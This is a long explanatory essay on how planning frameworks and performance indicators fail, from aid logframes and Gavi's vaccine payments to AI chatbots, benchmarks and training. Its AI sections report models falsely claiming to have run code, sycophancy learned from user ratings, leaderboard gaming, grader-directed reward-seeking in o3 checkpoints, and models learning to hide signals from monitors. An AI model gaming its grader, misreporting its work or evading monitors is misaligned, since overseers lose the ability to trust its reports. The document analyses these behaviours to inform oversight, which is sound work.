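If 1,000 households hear about the chatbot and 80% get through each step that follows, 800 ask it a question, 640 get a correct answer, 512 send in a claim, 410 receive money and 328 stop going short. If the developer improves the model so that 99% of answers are correct, the number that stop going short rises only to about 406. For 80% of the households to stop going short, about 96% would have to get through each step.

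These percentages are usually guesses, and the result depends partly on how many steps the author divides the chain into. An author who splits one step into two and assigns 80% to each will get a lower result without having learned anything. The calculation is more useful for comparing steps than for forecasting.

The midwives' tool in IDinsight's example shows how a later link can fail, because it helps a mother only if she can reach a hospital with room for her. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly identifies 90 of 100 high-risk women, midwives refer 80, 40 reach the hospital, and it has beds for 25. A better model would score higher on a test, but no more women would be admitted because the beds are already full.

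IDinsight's example is also hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show why IDinsight wants to add a step to the existing four-level framework. The levels cover whether the model is accurate, whether people can use the product, whether it changes what users do, and whether lives improve as a result. The first three focus on the model and its user, in this case the midwife, rather than on the mother, who is supposed to benefit.

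The additional step is a process evaluation, which compares how a programme was delivered with how its planners expected it to be delivered. Evaluators start from a theory of change that includes everyone whose behaviour matters, not only the users. They write down what each person must do differently, then use records, surveys, interviews and observation to find where those changes are not happening. For the city's chatbot, they might sit in the benefits office and find that caseworkers reject claims that arrive without a form the chatbot never mentions. They might also find that staff put less effort into advising people because they think the chatbot now does it. IDinsight raises the same worry about teachers and AI tutors.

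A process evaluation doesn't estimate what would have happened without the tool. IDinsight recommends fixing the delivery first and paying for an impact study only when the programme is ready for a fair test. This is sensible for a new service, and it reduces the risk of blaming a model for poor results caused by a shortage of hospital beds. But a harmful system shouldn't stay in use while its owners keep postponing the study that might show the harm.

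### How logframes go wrong

Many logframes aren't logical. Gasper describes how people commonly put relevant-sounding information into each box without checking whether one row leads to the next. Often somebody fills in the table after the project has been designed, because the funder wants one. By 1994 an official at Britain's aid ministry was describing logframes there as boxes that staff filled in at the last minute to secure funding.

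Another fault, which USAID staff called "jamming", is to squeeze too many steps into four rows so that a small project appears to reach a grand goal. The city's logframe does this. Reducing hardship from 30% to 27% of 90,000 households means getting 2,700 households out of hardship. The chatbot is supposed to produce only 3,000 new awards, so nine out of ten of the newly paid households would have to be in hardship now and escape it. The hardship rate in the citywide survey will also rise and fall with rents and wages. Gasper criticises a manpower planning project in Jamaica for similarly using the national unemployment rate as its measure. He recommends following the people the project dealt with and comparing them with similar people it did not deal with. The city could do that with households that receive their first payment.

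The assumptions column is often the emptiest part of a logframe. Gasper found entries such as "proper implementation", which only repeats the plan, or nothing. He partly blames the layout, because people reach the last column tired after a long struggle with the indicators. But the incentives matter more, because a planner who wants money quickly has little reason to list the ways the project could fail.

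Bakewell and Garbutt (2005), in *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, heard the same from people who use the method. One said that risks are "just put in for completeness' sake". Bakewell and Garbutt suggest that planners may fear a full list of risks would deter donors or undermine the whole argument.

An AI company could fill the column with disclaimers in the same way. Its safety argument may well depend on assumptions such as "users follow the terms of service" and "deployers check important outputs", but these also shift the blame to someone else if things go wrong. The test from the rice project applies here, so the company should look in its records for how often people actually check the outputs. If it has no such records, it should collect them or design the product for users who don't check.

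Even a good logframe can do harm if nobody changes it. Gasper calls this "lock-frame". MacArthur reports that USAID reviewed 263 project evaluations in 1984 and found many cases where the original assumptions had become irrelevant after a few years but were still in the logframe. Bakewell and Garbutt describe a charity's local partner in Central America that had promised to put up a building to expand a business. The business turned out to be losing money, but the partner still felt bound by the logframe and eventually begged for permission to postpone the building work.

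Consulting more people can make a logframe harder to change. One charity spent two years agreeing a logframe for a water project. Several charities had put so much work into negotiating their logframes that nobody wanted to reopen them. The German aid agency GTZ had a similar experience with its planning method, ZOPP, which relied on group workshops. Staff said it often made objectives clearer, but plans became rigid rules, and people avoided changes that would look like admitting a mistake. GTZ relaunched the method in 1996–97 as one tool among many.

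A logframe also directs attention to the effects its author intended. An evaluator who checks the chatbot against its logframe will look at accuracy, conversations and payments, and may never ask about the closed telephone line. Staff who have to meet the targets may also start trying to improve the indicator and forget what it was meant to measure.

### Whether the tool or its users are at fault

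Defenders reply that most of these faults come from how people use the logframe. The original manual doesn't tell anyone to fill in the boxes at the end, ignore the assumptions or refuse to revise the table, and the consultants asked for the opposite. USAID's *The Logical Framework*, a set of suggested changes from 1973, also acknowledges that the tool gives no guidance on fairness unless the author writes fairness into the objectives, and that it doesn't show that a project is the best way to reach its goal. MacArthur argues that these limits shouldn't count as disadvantages, since the logframe was never meant to do such things.

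Gasper argues that a tool's demands on its users are part of the tool. A logframe needs time, training and an organisation that wants to hear about problems. An agency that introduces logframes is assuming that it has these things, and if it doesn't, the method will fail, just as a rice project fails when the rain it assumed doesn't come. Bakewell and Garbutt add that people who have heard all the warnings still make the same mistakes.

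It is hard to settle this with the evidence available.

 

Bakewell and Garbutt had replies from 18 organisations and spoke only to people at headquarters, so they can show which complaints are common but not how often projects suffer. Gasper notes that funders have been slow to study the method's effects. Neither source cites a comparison of similar projects with and without a logframe. Still, skilled agencies in several countries made the same mistakes over thirty years, which is more than I would expect from carelessness alone. Most likely, the logframe helps people think through a project but gets worse when funding depends on it, because whoever writes it then gains by making the plan look certain.

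### Probabilities on targets

A logframe presents every target with the same confidence. A 2026 proposal for charitable grants, including those that fund work on AI governance, would attach a probability to each target. It covers what grant recipients achieve, not how AI systems behave. The donor and the charity would agree on a few indicators in writing before the grant is paid. The charity would estimate its chance of meeting each target, and the two would score the results once a year, including the failures.

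For the chatbot, the city might give the accuracy target an 85% chance, the rise in benefit payments 35% and the fall in hardship 5%. A councillor who saw those figures would read the table very differently. The probabilities also discourage misleading plans, because staff who have promised too much have to admit that a target is unlikely, and targets that all have a 95% chance are probably too easy.

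Over time, the donor can check whether the estimates were honest. If a charity gives ten targets a 90% chance each and meets only six, it was probably overconfident. If the estimates were correct and the targets independent, a result this bad would happen about one time in 80. But targets are rarely independent. One bad model update could make the chatbot miss several at once, so a single year's results are only weak evidence of overconfidence.

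The idea suits AI projects with uncertain benefits, such as the city's, but is a poor fit for minimum safety requirements. A donor may be happy to fund a project with a 30% chance of a large success, but a regulator shouldn't accept a 30% chance that a chatbot keeps residents' data private, however honest the estimate. A company that expects a penalty for each missed target will also choose easy targets or state low probabilities, so the method works best where the reporter faces little penalty for an honest failure.

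### When the model changes

The chatbot's logframe runs for three years, but the developer may replace the model every few months. Some targets remain valid when the model changes. For example, the share of entitled households that receive housing benefit means the same thing whichever model answers the questions.

The accuracy target is less reliable because a yearly average can hide a change between models. Suppose one model gets 91% of answers right from January to June and its replacement gets 99% right from July to December. With equal samples from each period, the average for the year is 95%, and the city reports that it met the target, even though residents received far more wrong answers than the plan allowed for six months. If the order were reversed, the same average would hide that the service had just become much worse. The city should report each version's accuracy separately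 and test the old and new models on the same questions before it switches.

A new model can also alter the theory of change. If it can fill in and submit the claim form itself, the household no longer has to, but the chatbot may now submit a false statement in somebody's name. No target in the original table covers that risk. A model change should therefore trigger a review of the assumptions as well as a new accuracy test.

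Aid agencies have dealt with a slower version of this problem. MacArthur distinguishes "blueprint" projects, such as a building with fixed drawings, from "process" projects, whose managers expect to replan as they learn how people respond. In a process project, the goal normally stays the same and the purpose changes little, but the outputs and inputs may change a lot. Britain's aid ministry accepted having several successive logframes on file for one project. One format USAID suggested in 1973 puts the original plan and assumptions beside the current ones, so a reader can see what has changed.

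An AI monitoring plan could work the same way, with a stable purpose at the top and a dated, versioned set of outputs and assumptions below. A company might revise a target because it is about to miss it. Keeping the old target in the file, with the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it, makes this easier to spot.

Bakewell and Garbutt would go further and agree only on the goal and the first steps, then judge an organisation by how well it explains its changes of direction. Donors would penalise organisations for failing to learn rather than for departing from the plan. I think this is right for a city that is improving its own service. A regulator has to be stricter with a company that gains from reporting good results, since the company can describe almost any failure as a lesson. Limits such as the 1% ceiling on answers that wrongly discourage a claim should stay fixed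 through every model change unless someone outside the company agrees to change them.

The logframe's two right-hand columns, verification and assumptions, are the parts most worth borrowing. Its single chain and single goal are less useful because an AI product may have many uses and many kinds of user. MacArthur observes that no logframe is neutral, since each party that writes one lists the others' behaviour as an assumption. The city assumes that the developer will announce model changes, while the developer's own plan may assume that the city tests each new version. If they compare the two tables before signing the contract, they can find the conditions each has left to the other and decide who will be responsible for them.

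## How indicators stop measuring what they were chosen for

The city in the last example may renew the developer's contract if at least 95% of the chatbot's answers are correct, and somebody may lose a budget if the figure is lower. Once decisions like these depend on an indicator, it can improve because people work on the indicator itself rather than on what it was chosen to measure. This is called indicator capture, and it can also happen when an AI system is trained. Some indicators mislead even though nobody has tried to influence them, so the remedy depends on what went wrong.

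### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem, now called Campbell's law, in a mid-1970s paper on social experiments. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

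Campbell's examples include American police departments, which politicians judged by the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise this share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted the number. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that the pressure also corrupted the justice system. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false.

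Campbell also compared Chicago's voting figures with its census. People trusted the census more, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell attributed this to the fact that votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little. The comparison covers two cases, and Campbell acknowledged that most of the evidence for the law was anecdotal.

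Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its controls on lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and the quantity of money grew much faster than the relationship predicted. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships broke down in other rich countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to follow.

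Goodhart turned this observation into a joke for a 1975 conference in Australia, saying that whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the more familiar wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The British banks responded to new rules without cheating, and their response changed what the figure meant. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even when everyone is honest, whereas most of Campbell's examples involve people with something to hide. Both laws have exceptions. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index had stayed fairly sound despite its use in policy, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

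### Five kinds of failure

At least five different problems can make an indicator go wrong, though people often use Goodhart's law to explain them all. One way to tell them apart is to ask what an honest recount would show.

| Failure | What has happened | What an honest recount would find |
|---|---|---|
| Poor indicator | The figure never tracked the outcome well | Often the same figure |
| False reporting | Somebody recorded work that didn't happen | A worse figure |
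| Effort moved to the indicator | Staff did real work, but of a kind that raises the figure and not the outcome | The same figure |
| Selection of easy cases | Staff served or reported the cases that would look good | The same figure for those cases, but a worse one for everybody else |
| Revised target | Somebody changed the standard to fit the results | The same figure, against an easier standard |

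Audits can find and deter false reports, but an agency that responds to every bad indicator with more audits will miss most of these problems.

### Misleading without gaming

Vaccination coverage is the number of children vaccinated divided by the number who should have been. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), written with the African Population and Health Research Center, describes innocent errors in both numbers. Clinics may report the doses they sent out instead of the doses they gave, or vaccinate the same child twice. The population figure may come from an old census or a local health worker's estimate.

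Suppose a district vaccinates 8,000 young children. It had 8,500 according to the census projection, but families have moved in since the census and there are now 10,000. The district reports coverage of 94%, while the true figure is 80%. Nobody has lied, and an auditor who checks every injection against the clinic's register will find no error.

Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) give an AI example in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. These figures are compatible, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try, for example, will get five independent tries all right about 86% of the time.

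Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do but not the worst. A single-try score measures fairly how often a model is right, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody can depend on the model for the same task every day. The Google researchers built their test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its failure rates don't apply to easy questions. But the gap between a model's single-try score and its score for consistency can arise even if no developer gamed the test.

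### False reports and Gavi's payments

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, ran the best-known aid scheme of this kind. From 2000, it offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). The reports came from the countries' own health records.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. In 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children up to 2006. The surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified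 about $150 million.

Lim and colleagues found that six countries overstated their increase by a factor of four and ten others by more than a factor of two, while eight countries reported too few children. In Niger and Mali, official figures showed coverage close to 100% when surveys showed it nearer 50%.

Governments had a motive to lie, but a gap between reports and surveys doesn't prove that anybody did. In the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), Lim said the researchers didn't know exactly why the gap was so large. Clinics might have kept poor records, or health workers might have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. The timing was stronger evidence, because the gaps began to widen when Gavi started paying. The gap was larger where Gavi paid, even after the statistical analysis allowed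 for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them.

Other researchers were cautious. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary that HealthDay (2008) reported. According to a Center for Global Development post, survey figures had been lower than official ones for many years, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Some mothers forget a dose when surveyed, and the true figure usually lies between the two.

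Most of the worldwide gap between official and survey coverage in 2006 already existed around the time of Gavi's launch. Official coverage was then 81% and survey coverage 69%, a gap of 12 percentage points. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, a gap of 16 points. That earlier gap can't explain the missing 6.5 million children, because Gavi paid for increases, and a constant error doesn't change the size of an increase. But an error that grows each year, such as a population projection that falls further behind the true population, could explain some of them.

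Gavi didn't pay for measles vaccinations under this scheme, so comparing them with DTP3 helps to separate the effect of its payments from generally poor records. According to the Center for Global Development report, over-reporting of DTP3 rose after the payments began, while over-reporting of measles vaccination stayed constant. Sandefur and Glassman (2014) concluded in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* that governments had misreported to donors. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the Center for Global Development's summary of their work, attributes a 5% overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries to the payments.

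Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, found no sign that official figures inflated DTP3 coverage more than coverage of other vaccines and doses. The researchers, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared 71 national surveys with official figures for the same children. Official DTP3 coverage was typically 27 percentage points higher than survey coverage. The typical gaps for the other vaccines and doses they examined, including measles and polio, were between 26 and 30 points. The gaps were also similar across vaccines in countries eligible for Gavi's support.

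The size of these gaps is weak evidence of dishonesty, because Dolan and MacNeil counted a vaccination only if the family could show a card recording it, and many families lose the card. In a 2013–14 survey of the Democratic Republic of Congo, cards confirmed DTP3 for 24% of children, but the figure was 60% when interviewers also accepted the family's word, according to *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage*. Lost cards lower the survey figure for every vaccine, though, so comparing vaccines is still informative.

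The study is less informative about what the payments did, because it covers 2009 to 2013, years after they began, and has no earlier figures for comparison. If official reports had overstated DTP3 by 22 points and measles by 27 before the payments, and the payments then raised the DTP3 error to 27, a study of the later years would find equal errors and miss the five-point increase. Payments could also have spread the error to other vaccines, since a nurse who invents a child for the register may well record a full set of injections. The steady measles figures count against this, at least for the earlier years.

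The studies suggest that Gavi's payments made the reports less accurate, but that poor records account for much, perhaps most, of the gap between reports and surveys. Vaccinating children matters more than accurate reporting, and surveys still found 7.4 million more children vaccinated. Gavi paid about $39 for each of them instead of $20. Whether that was good value depends on how many would have received the vaccine without the scheme, which comparing reports with surveys can't show.

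School enrolment is a similar case, but the false information came from lower down the reporting chain. Several African governments abolished primary school fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil. Center for Global Development researchers found that official enrolment rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than survey estimates before the change, and that the gap then grew by about 10 points. In Tanzania, nearly every child was enrolled according to official figures, but a household survey found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not.

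Schools may have reported part of that increase honestly. When registration is free, more families may register a child who seldom attends, and surveys that ask about attendance won't count that child. But schools also had a reason to keep such names on the list. Sandefur and Glassman distinguish this case, in which schools misled their own governments, from the vaccine case, in which governments misreported to donors.

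An AI company could likewise pass on false figures in good faith if it relies on its systems' reports of their own work. In April 2025 the research group Transluce described a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model that often produced false claims of having run code, though it had no tool for doing so. One such claim was that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. A deployer that counts completed tasks from such claims will report too many, and so will a regulator that receives its figures. Transluce didn't establish that a reward caused the false claims, so the case shows false reporting but not necessarily indicator capture.

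### Effort that moves to the indicator

An indicator can improve without any false reports. In a simple example, an agent has 10 units of effort. Each unit of real work adds 1 to both the indicator and the outcome. Each unit of gaming, such as drilling pupils on likely exam questions, adds 2 to the indicator and nothing to the outcome.

| How the agent spends 10 units | Indicator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
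| All on real work | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each | 15 | 5 |
| All on gaming | 20 | 0 |

An agent whose pay depends only on the indicator will choose the last row. A payer who looks only at the indicator will think performance has doubled.

The model also reproduces the collapse Goodhart described. Before the payer uses the indicator, nobody games it, so agents differ only in how hard they work and the indicator equals the outcome. A researcher would find a perfect correlation and recommend the indicator as a target. Once pay depends on the indicator, the correlation reverses among agents who all spend 10 units but game to different degrees, and those who achieve the least score highest.

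Real agents usually care about the outcome too. Suppose the payer offers *w* for each point on the indicator, and the agent values each unit of outcome at *v*. A unit of real work is then worth *w* + *v* to the agent, and a unit of gaming is worth 2*w*. The agent prefers real work as long as *v* is greater than *w*. A small bonus therefore won't lead a nurse who cares about patients to game the indicator, but a large one can. This fits Campbell's claim that the damage grows as the indicator is used more, although real people would probably shift their effort gradually rather than all at once.

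A bonus tied to an indicator can improve the outcome even when the agent games the indicator. An agent who puts in 4 units of effort without a bonus, all on real work, might put in 10 with one, half on real work and half on gaming. The indicator rises from 4 to 15, mostly because of the gaming, but the outcome also rises, from 4 to 5. So evidence of gaming alone isn't enough to decide whether to end a payment scheme.

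*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes effort shifting in this way in a randomised trial in Kenya. A charity offered primary school teachers prizes based on their pupils' scores in certain exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on exams that didn't count towards the prizes. Teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The sessions took place and the scores were correct, so an audit would have found nothing wrong.

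In the American town of Texarkana around 1970, contractors were paid according to how much each pupil's test score improved. They taught pupils the answers to questions that would appear in the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, and that they had achieved it.

### When training finds the shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a developer has an AI model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If behaviour that doesn't serve the developer's goal also scores well, training will make it more likely too.

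In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them and agreed with them too readily, praising poor ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes a model's flattery partly to an indicator, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on these ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI judged that the new signal had weakened the influence of the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company had made several changes at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

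User ratings had influenced the model in training, and users' approval also counted in favour of releasing the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Because the trial measured approval again, it could hardly reveal that the model had become too eager to please.

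Meta's entry in the public ranking on the website Chatbot Arena was more deliberate. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and labelled as experimental, and it ranked second. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta had released for download ranked only 32nd when the site added it soon afterwards. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they measured a model that deployers could not use.

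Training may also teach a model a more general habit than flattery, that of finding out what its grader wants and providing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for it in versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

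This is better evidence than the sycophancy case because the experiment made what the grader would reward conflict with what everyone else wanted. In ordinary use the two mostly coincide, so an observer can't tell which one a helpful model is following. But the experiment followed one run of one model and left out the safety training a released product would receive, so it doesn't show how strongly current products seek reward.

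*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread in training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 training attempts. If every attempt is at the same task, a trick that works only there can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, the trick can earn a reward at most 10 times, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can still earn one up to 1,000 times.

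Careful, honest work also succeeds across many tasks, so variety in tasks doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. Much depends on how often graders mistake work that only looks good for good work, which in the effort model is how often gaming scores 2 where real work scores 1. The prediction still needs testing on the large training runs that matter most.

A regulator can often predict how a company will respond to a target from what the company stands to gain, but a developer predicting how a model will respond has to look for anything that raises the score, including methods no employee would think of. Training a model against a monitor's signal can also make that signal unreliable, if the model learns to hide what the monitor looks for.

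### Easy cases and favourable results

Campbell described an American employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. The placements were real, but the office's figures became a worse guide to how well it served its clients as a whole.

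The Kenyan charity foresaw a version of this problem. Teachers could have raised their average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam, so the prize formula penalised teachers for every pupil who didn't take it. More pupils then took the exam, although the dropout rate didn't change.

The city's chatbot could select easy cases by refusing hard ones. Suppose 80% of residents' questions are easy and the chatbot gets 98% of them right, while 20% are hard and it gets 78% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 94%, just below the target of 95%. If it refers half of the hard questions to a caseworker, the accuracy of the answers it gives rises to almost 96%, which meets the target even though none of its answers have improved.

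Referring a hard question to a person may be the right thing to do, so the city should report referrals beside accuracy rather than treat every referral as a failure. OpenAI did something similar when it announced its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025. It left 23 of 500 problems out of a programming test because they wouldn't run on its computers, and reported a score of 54.6%. It added that the score would be 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures, so readers could see how much the omission might matter. There is no sign that OpenAI chose those problems for their difficulty.

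A developer can also choose which results to publish, as developers could on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models there before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average.

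The site's operators replied that every developer was free to test as many models as it liked. That may make the arrangement fair between large companies, but the best score can still be inaccurate. New votes after release can correct for luck, but not for a variant that won by suiting the voters' tastes when the product's users need something else.

### Targets that follow the results

People can also redefine a target in a way that makes it easier to meet. At the World Food Summit in 1996, governments promised to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, they promised instead to halve the proportion of people suffering from hunger, and the United Nations later measured progress from 1990. If the population grows by 40%, halving the proportion reduces the number of hungry people by only 30%. The philosopher Thomas Pogge criticised these changes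 for making the promise much easier to keep. Yet a proportion is also a reasonable measure for a growing population, so the change doesn't prove that anybody wanted an easier target.

Anthropic made a similarly ambiguous change in May 2025, when it narrowed a security standard in its safety policy so that the standard no longer required protection against some employees who might try to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Critics were able to notice the change because the company published it. It is unclear from the dates alone whether Anthropic revised the standard because of the coming release or because it had concluded that the old wording was unrealistic.

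Outsiders can rarely settle such questions about motive, but they can ask for results under both the old and new standards. If the city lowers its accuracy target from 95% to 92%, it should also state in its next report whether the chatbot met the old target.

### What can keep an indicator useful

Many people, including Campbell, have assumed that using several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem, although the management researcher V. F. Ridgway doubted it as early as 1956. In the effort model, adding indicators helps when real work raises all of them and gaming raises only one. Suppose the payer uses three indicators and pays for the total. A unit of real work adds 1 to each indicator, while a unit of gaming adds 2 to only one. Real work then earns 3 per unit and gaming earns 2, so the agent does the real work. With two indicators, both would earn 2 and the agent would be indifferent.

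Using three indicators loses its advantage if one trick raises them all. For example, user ratings, repeat visits and conversation length may all rise when a chatbot flatters people. A useful second indicator is one that the same trick would leave unchanged or make worse, such as an expert's judgement of whether the advice was correct. Adding more graders and more kinds of task makes each narrow trick less rewarding for a model, but if van der Weij and colleagues are right, it may also strengthen a general tendency to work out what graders want.

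A payer can also rotate indicators by drawing one of the three at random after the work is done and paying on that one alone. Real work then always earns 1 per unit, while gaming one indicator earns 2 a third of the time, or 0.67 on average. This is cheaper because the payer measures only one indicator each time, but it makes trends hard to follow, since this year's figure may have no counterpart from last year. An overseer who rotates indicators should therefore measure at least one the same way every year and attach no reward to it.

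**Hidden measures.** AI testers often keep their questions private so that developers can't prepare for them. This works less well if developers can submit many versions and learn each score, because they can keep whatever scores well without ever reading the questions. Limiting the number of submissions and replacing old questions both help. It is also only fair that a clinic or a developer know the standard it has to meet, so a regulator should publish the standard and keep only the specific cases secret, as examiners do.

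**Keeping some measures out of rewards and training** is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, at least as a way of detecting the problem. The unrewarded exams in Kenya showed that the prizes hadn't produced general learning, and the unrewarded measles figures helped researchers separate Gavi's effect from poor record-keeping. When a rewarded measure improves and an unrewarded measure of the same outcome doesn't, the overseer has reason to investigate.

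Keeping a measure out of payment and training decisions is difficult. A developer may never train on a test but still try version after version until one passes, and that pass may be partly luck, just as the best of 27 scores may be. The measure also has to affect some decisions, or there would be no reason to collect it. A sensible compromise is to let a bad result start an investigation without automatically cutting a payment or feeding into training. If the measure later becomes part of the reward, the overseer needs a new one that is kept out of the reward.

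Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, report that Gavi later began to require two household surveys every five years and an explanation whenever estimates of coverage differed by more than 5%. Payments then depended on both the surveys and official records. A health ministry has less control over what families tell an interviewer than over its own registers. But Campbell expected that once surveys decided budgets, local politicians would campaign to get people to give favorable answers. Fan and McQueston also wondered whether the checks would make records more accurate or only expose the errors in them.

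When the agent cares about the outcome, another option is to weaken the reward, because the effort model predicts that such an agent will work honestly if the bonus is small. Weaker rewards suit nurses and teachers better than AI models, because nobody can assume that an AI model cares about the outcome any more than training has made it care.

The city could combine these methods. It might pay the developer a small bonus for accuracy, graded on questions that the developer hasn't seen, and count referrals so that it would notice if refusing hard questions raised the score. The bonus wouldn't depend on the share of new awards that the city later reverses, and the contract would forbid the developer to train on those cases. If accuracy then rose from 94% to 97% while reversals also increased, the city should examine the reversed awards before paying the bonus.

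## Verifying reports and choosing the auditor

A well-chosen indicator is still useless if the people who report it make up the figures. Verification means checking reports by inspecting records, asking people or measuring again, and aid agencies do much of it in programmes that pay for results. In performance-based financing, a clinic receives a fixed sum for each delivery, vaccination or other service it reports. Gavi made governments a similar offer of $20 for each additional vaccinated child. A clinic can earn the money by treating more patients or by adding false names to its register, so the funder has to find out which it did.

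*Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) describes three layers of checks in a typical programme. District supervisors visit every clinic each month or quarter and compare its reported totals with its records. District teams also visit each quarter to assess quality. An independent organisation then repeats the check at a sample of clinics, and may trace patients to ask whether they received the service.

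### What a register can't show

A register check can find a wrong total or a missing signature, but it can't show that the patient exists. *A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares register checks with patient interviews in a Zimbabwean programme that offered men and boys circumcision, which reduces their risk of catching HIV from women. Population Services International (PSI), a charity, ran the programme with the health ministry, and both PSI and its clinic staff earned a payment for each circumcision.

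| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Records that verifiers looked for at clinics | 36,877 | |
| Records complete enough to count | 34,713 | 94% of those records |
| Patients drawn at random from complete records | 3,676 | |
| Patients whom verifiers managed to interview | 2,010 | 55% of patients drawn |
| Patients whose answers fitted the record | 1,668 | 45% of patients drawn |

A funder who looked only at the registers would have concluded that 94% of the reported work was sound. The interviews confirmed the records of 45% of the sampled patients, contradicted 9% and left 45% unresolved. If we take the patients' answers at face value, the share of accurate records could be between 45% and 91%, depending on how many of the missing patients were real.

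The contradictions also need careful interpretation. Of the 342 patients whose answers didn't fit, 151 said that nobody had circumcised them. Many of them had registered and then changed their minds, and staff often filled in forms in advance. The other 191 had been circumcised but gave an implausible date, district or method. Most of them got only the date wrong, which may just be poor memory.

The missing patients are harder to interpret. Neighbours and village leaders had never heard of 35% of the sampled patients, while the verifiers had expected about 15%. Verifiers found several forms with identical signatures, and some addresses were on streets where the houses had been demolished. Three verifiers arrived to find nurses filling in forms with no patients present. But nearly half the verifiers had met patients who admitted giving false details, some because of stigma and some because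 they were boys whose parents had refused consent. Most verifiers suspected that staff had invented records, but they had no hard evidence.

A clinic's score on the register check also didn't predict its score on the patient interviews (the correlation was −0.03). When Gorman and colleagues used each check to sort 136 locations by whether they overstated their work by at least 10%, the two checks agreed on only 58, fewer than the roughly 68 expected from coin tosses. So a funder can't save money by interviewing patients only where the register check finds problems.

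False entries often begin in a clinic's own register. Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde (2022, *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing*) studied six clinics in Burkina Faso and found deliberate falsification in the medical registers, where auditors could not easily detect it. An auditor's count that matches the clinic's report may show only that the clinic copied its own figures correctly.

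The same is true of AI agents, such as the early version of o3 that falsely claimed to have run code. Comparing an agent's summary with its own account of its steps isn't an independent check, because the agent wrote both. The deployer should look for a record that the agent didn't write, such as the mail server's log of a message or the customer's bank statement.

Gorman and colleagues recommend cutting a clinic's payment when a patient's answers contradict the record, but they advise caution when verifiers can't find the patient, since the clinic may not be to blame. The patient may have moved away or given a false name. An overseer can be stricter with an AI company about missing logs, because the company largely controls whether it keeps them.

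### Who checks the checkers
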